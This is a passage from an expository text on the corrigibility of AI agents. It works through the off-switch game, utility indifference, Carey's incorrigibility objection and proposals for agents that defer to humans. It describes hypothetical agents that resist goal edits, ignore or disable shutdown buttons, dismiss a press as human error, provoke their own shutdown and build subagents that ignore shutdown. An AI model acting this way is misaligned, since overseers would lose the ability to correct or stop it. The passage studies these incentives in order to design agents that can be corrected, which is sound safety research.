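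The recovered reward depends on the reference model and the value of β. It also reflects the beliefs of the people who compared the answers. If they thought antibiotics cured colds, an auditor who recovered the reward perfectly could still find that recommending antibiotics looked like a goal in itself.

An active inference agent with two distributions needs no reference model, because the logarithm of its preference prior already gives the reward, apart from the value it places on information. For an agent with one distribution, the reference is the forecast it would make if it had no preferences. Both one-distribution camera agents store a drip as half as probable as a dry pipe. Without preferences, the first agent would forecast the two as equally likely, so it values a drip log 2 = 0.69 less than a dry pipe. The second would still forecast a drip as half as likely, so it values the two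 equally.

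## Correcting an agent whose values are stored as beliefs

An overseer who discovers that an agent has the wrong goal needs to change the goal without damaging what the agent knows. The agent may also try to prevent the change. These two problems are largely independent, because an agent may resist or allow the change whether its goal is easy or hard to edit.

### Changing the goal

Suppose the overseer of the bus depot wants the manager to count a replacement engine as costing 1 instead of 0.5. With a model-based agent, the overseer only has to edit that number, and the wear probability stays the same. The agent still keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones, which remains the best policy.

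A Q-learner has no stored cost to change, so the overseer might subtract the extra 0.5 from the table's entries for replacing an engine. At high mileage, the entry for replacing would fall from 4.31 to 3.81, while the entry for keeping would stay at 4.08, so the agent would stop replacing worn engines. This is a mistake, because at the new cost replacing is worth 2.41 and keeping only 2.37. The entry for keeping still reflects the old, lower cost of replacing the engine one period later. Calculating the right entries requires the wear probability, which isn't in the table.

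The overseer could instead change the reward and let the agent relearn. Suppose each step moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. After about six replacements at the new cost, the entry for replacing a worn engine falls below the outdated entry for keeping it. The agent then starts to keep some engines it should replace, so its behaviour gets worse before it improves. These mistakes can continue for a long time, since every entry has to fall by between 1.5 and 1.9.

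An active inference agent with a separate preference prior is more like the model-based manager. Suppose the camera agent's overseer wants it to leave the clear camera off. The overseer can raise the preference for a blank screen and shrink the other two preferences in proportion, which leaves the agent's probability of a leak at 1/2. But the overseer has to raise the preference from 0.4 to above about 0.49 to change what the agent does. At 0.45, the information gain still outweighs the agent's preferences. The edit will last only if the agent doesn't learn its preferences from experience.

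If the agent has only one distribution, the overseer can't change its preferences without changing its predictions. Both one-distribution camera agents store 1/7 for a drip, 2/7 for a dry pipe and 4/7 for a blank screen. To make the agent indifferent between drips and dry pipes, the overseer can double the entry for a drip and rescale, which gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. But this also raises the probability the agent assigns to a drip when the camera is on from 1/3 to 1/2, although it has received no new information about the valves.

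The edit also affects the two agents' preferences differently. The first agent liked drips half as much as dry pipes, so doubling its preference for drips makes it indifferent, as intended. The second was already indifferent, so it now prefers drips by two to one. Without knowing an agent's beliefs, an overseer can therefore strengthen a preference by a chosen factor but can't set it to a chosen level.

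### Why an agent might resist

Suppose the overseer plans to change the manager's reward so that the manager never replaces an engine. Under the current rewards, a low-mileage engine is worth 5.34 if the manager follows its own policy but only 3.45 if the manager never replaces an engine. If its world model includes the overseer's plan, the manager will give up as much as the difference, 1.89 in reward, to prevent the change.

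Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent has this incentive even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. For a shutdown button, this means the agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button
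- not try to prevent a press
- not try to cause one
- build only other agents that also obey the button
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

A Q-learner is harder to edit than the model-based manager, but it may have no incentive to resist being edited. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally in future, so in effect they ignore the possibility that someone will change their software. The targets used to update the Q-learner's table assume that it will take the best action later, even if it will no longer be free to do so.

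### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes making the agent uncertain about its own reward. A robot wants whatever is good for a particular human, but isn't sure what that is. It therefore stores its values partly as a belief, which is a probability distribution over U, the value of its planned action to the human.

The robot has three options. It can act immediately, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or press the off switch.

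Suppose the plan has a 0.6 probability of producing a benefit of 1 and a 0.4 probability of causing a harm of 1.5. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, a human who knows which outcome the plan would have will allow it only when it is beneficial. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the robot defers to the human.

For a human who always chooses correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

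Δ = min { P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both benefit and harm are possible, for the same reason that free information can't lower expected utility in general. The human's decision is informative because it depends on U. A random power cut would give the robot no information about U, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

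An agent in an ordinary MDP can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the average reward if it can't learn any more about the reward. Here the average is 0, and the robot does better than 0 only because the human's decision gives it more evidence.

Like the bandit player, this robot has a fixed preference, in this case for whatever is good for the human, and evidence changes only its estimate of what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result depends on the AI already trying to optimise a human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

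### A prior that leaves out the harm

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the robot a prior in which the plan is certain to bring the benefit of 1. To the robot, acting immediately then seems to be worth 1, and waiting can't be worth more. If the human might press the switch by mistake, waiting is worth less. A press can't change the robot's belief, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of 0.

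Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection with an example of an error in the reward function, and says that the example would need only a trivial modification to show an erroneous prior instead. The off-switch game belongs to the CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) framework. In the example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot counts the −50 as 54.

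A robot with the error takes the risky action regardless of what the human orders. The human loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives the human 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the button.

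One proposed safeguard is for the robot to obey for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicts the human's orders badly. Carey replies that this works only if the rest of the model is sound. For example, the robot's model might treat shutting down and some harmful action as the same action. The model would predict every order correctly during the trial, and afterward the robot would choose the harmful action whenever the human would have chosen shutdown.

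*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that, as far as its author knows, Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors never believed CIRL solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, and leaves mistaken models to future work. Carey's objection therefore limits the theorem's use without contradicting it. People need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake, and reasoning over every possible world and every possible value is intractable. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that people can verify and that the rest of the agent has no incentive to remove.

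### Human error and the end of uncertainty

A human who knows less, or makes mistakes, gives the robot less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and find that the advantage of waiting is

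Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain about U and the human's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

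The same trade-off appears in the two-outcome example if the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, whatever the outcome:

| Robot's probability of benefit | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 1.5% |

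As the robot learns more about what the human wants, it tolerates fewer human mistakes. Suppose it has reached the last row and thinks the human errs 10% of the time. If the human presses the switch, the odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 9:99, which is still a probability of only 0.083. If the robot could still act, it would attribute the press to human error and expect to gain 0.79 by ignoring it.

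Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's research programme. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which pressing the switch is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

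One reply is that a robot with little uncertainty left might be right about what the human wants, in which case ignoring a mistaken press of the off switch does the human no harm. Another is that the human may know facts the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could choose an action the human knew would be disastrous, so it would still have something to learn from a press. Keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would also make it defer for longer, but they find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

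The first reply fails if the robot has become confident in a false belief. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that sets out to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is uncertain about what satisfies people. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers want to correct its idea of what counts as good, but the system has no uncertainty about that, and evidence can correct only the parts of a goal that the designer has represented as uncertain.

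Differences in information can also give an AI reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the AI different private observations and finds that the AI sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer less.

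### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach leaves the agent's goal settled and changes how much the agent values shutdown. The designer can't simply choose a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose an agent can work normally, or give up 1 unit of reward to make someone either less likely or more likely to press the shutdown button.

| Action | Value if nobody presses | Probability of a press | Total if shutdown is worth 0 | Total if shutdown is worth 20 | Total with the correction below |
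|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent discourages people from pressing the shutdown button if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes them to press it if shutdown is worth too much. A shutdown reward of 10 would work here at first, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent which then won the lottery would have more to lose and would again want to prevent its shutdown.

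Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. Armstrong imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator, and changed the AI's utility so that it expected to do equally well whether or not the explosives went off. Soares and colleagues adapt this to the shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility of the agent's normal goal and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. After action a, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

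f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term of f compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press. The second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent's expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a], the same as if nobody had pressed it. The total doesn't depend on the probability of a press, which gives the last column of the table. The agent still shuts down after a press because f(a) doesn't depend on what it does next.

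Until this agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". Their simplest example is an agent whose reward is constant if a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, as if certain of tails, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. For the same reason, the devastated husband bet as if he were certain of his wife's survival.

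A designer makes this compensating change on purpose. The agent's stored probability of a press can remain accurate, so an engineer could still read it, but the agent's choices no longer reflect it.

### Side effects of indifference

An agent that behaves as if nobody will press the button doesn't prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues describe one that writes software for heavy machinery. If software that ignores the button is worth 10 and software that brings the machinery to a safe stop is worth 9.99, the agent chooses the first. It does so however likely a press is and however low U_S rates machinery that keeps running, because f offsets the low rating. The agent therefore won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to keep shutdown working in the systems it builds.

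The other, stranger side effect is that the agent may arrange for its own button to be pressed if an outcome is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can just watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10 and the agent builds it.

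Soares and colleagues compare this to how evidential decision theory can favour "managing the news". Conditioning on the button staying unpressed makes good luck look more likely, much as conditioning on the optimality variable made the risky action look good. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

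The problem arises partly because the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. Armstrong's original paper recommends tying the correction to an event whose probability the agent can't change, such as a quantum measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such events unriggable and show how to construct one. In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert, and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who have them. It gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. In one remedy, the reward for serving someone depends on whether that person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot's actual choices can't affect this, so it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

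This method isn't suitable for a shutdown button, because the overseer needs the actual press to matter. *Human Control* (2023) describes a later version, causal indifference, in which agents don't try to influence their instructions but prepare for all of them. These agents have reason to avoid building subagents that ignore shutdown. However, none of the algorithms the paper surveys satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' criteria.

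Carey finds another weakness in a simple version that compensates the agent only once it has reached a state where the button works. The agent will avoid that state for even a trivial benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. It enters the state, and can be shut down, when avoiding it would leave the agent slightly worse off. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times doesn't solve the problem, because its preferred action is then often undefined.

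### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can produce corrigibility in a class of POMDPs where shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, catastrophic states mistakenly give a positive reward, and the agent can get a large constant reward by tampering. The result is a warning about flawed rewards, but it doesn't rule out compensating the agent for shutdown, because the problem fixes the reward after shutdown at 0.

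Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separately defined utilities, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the safety utilities always override the task. Suppose the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order. Waiting for approval scores 1 on deference and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 7 = 14. Acting could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 from truthfulness, side effects and the task.

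This deference doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the human's wishes or competence, so it continues even when the human makes mistakes or the agent is no longer uncertain. The drawback is that the agent asks for approval before every action, whenever that option is available. Carey had noted that constant deference undermines the reason for giving an AI system autonomy. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on balance. A net benefit is guaranteed only if the human shuts the agent down whenever its plan is worse than shutdown.

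When an agent with learned utilities makes a single decision, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the error in learning and planning. Nayebi's theorem for many decisions is much more restrictive than it looks. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is scaled by the size of its utility. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore does not apply to the engine problem, where γ is 0.9.

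Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

Other recent proposals try to make correction independent of the agent's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* converts any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. It claims to meet the criteria of Soares and colleagues, and includes an extension for agents that build other agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has incomplete preferences and is neutral between trajectories of different lengths. The proposal drops the assumption, shared by Savage and by von Neumann and Morgenstern, that an agent can rank any two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*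 (2025) requires an agent's preferences about shutdown and its other preferences to be independent of each other.

Researchers also disagree about what correct behaviour would be. Soares and colleagues, like Thornley, don't want an agent to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because it might be good for an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

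### Would an active inference agent accept a correction?

A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether an active inference agent lets people change its preference prior or shut it down. The closest related work is by Wilson and colleagues, who argue that as agents gain more control over their surroundings, effective governance must shift from external constraints to changing the agents' prior preferences.

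Their evidence is a calculation for a simple maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. They measure the agent's control by its empowerment, the maximum amount of information its choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, rises to 1.58 bits after the agent looks at a cue that reveals where the cheese is, and falls to 0 if the agent enters either side, because it must then stay there. Nobody in the example tries to correct the agent, so the calculation can't show whether changing its preferences would work better than a physical constraint.

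The theory suggests that an active inference agent could resist correction. If the camera agent could foresee an edit that would make it leave the clear camera off, and could block the edit without affecting anything else, it would favour blocking it by 0.35, the clear camera's current advantage in expected free energy.

Calling the preferences a prior doesn't make them uncertain in the way the off-switch game requires. The camera agent's 0.2 for a drip measures how much it wants to see one, not how likely it thinks drips are to be good, so an overseer's objection gives it no evidence about what it should want. To get the off-switch result, the designer would have to add a hidden variable for what the overseer wants, make the agent's preferences depend on that variable, and treat the overseer's actions as observations of it. The agent would then have a reason to defer, but a mistaken prior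 over the variable could remove that reason, as it did for Carey's robot.
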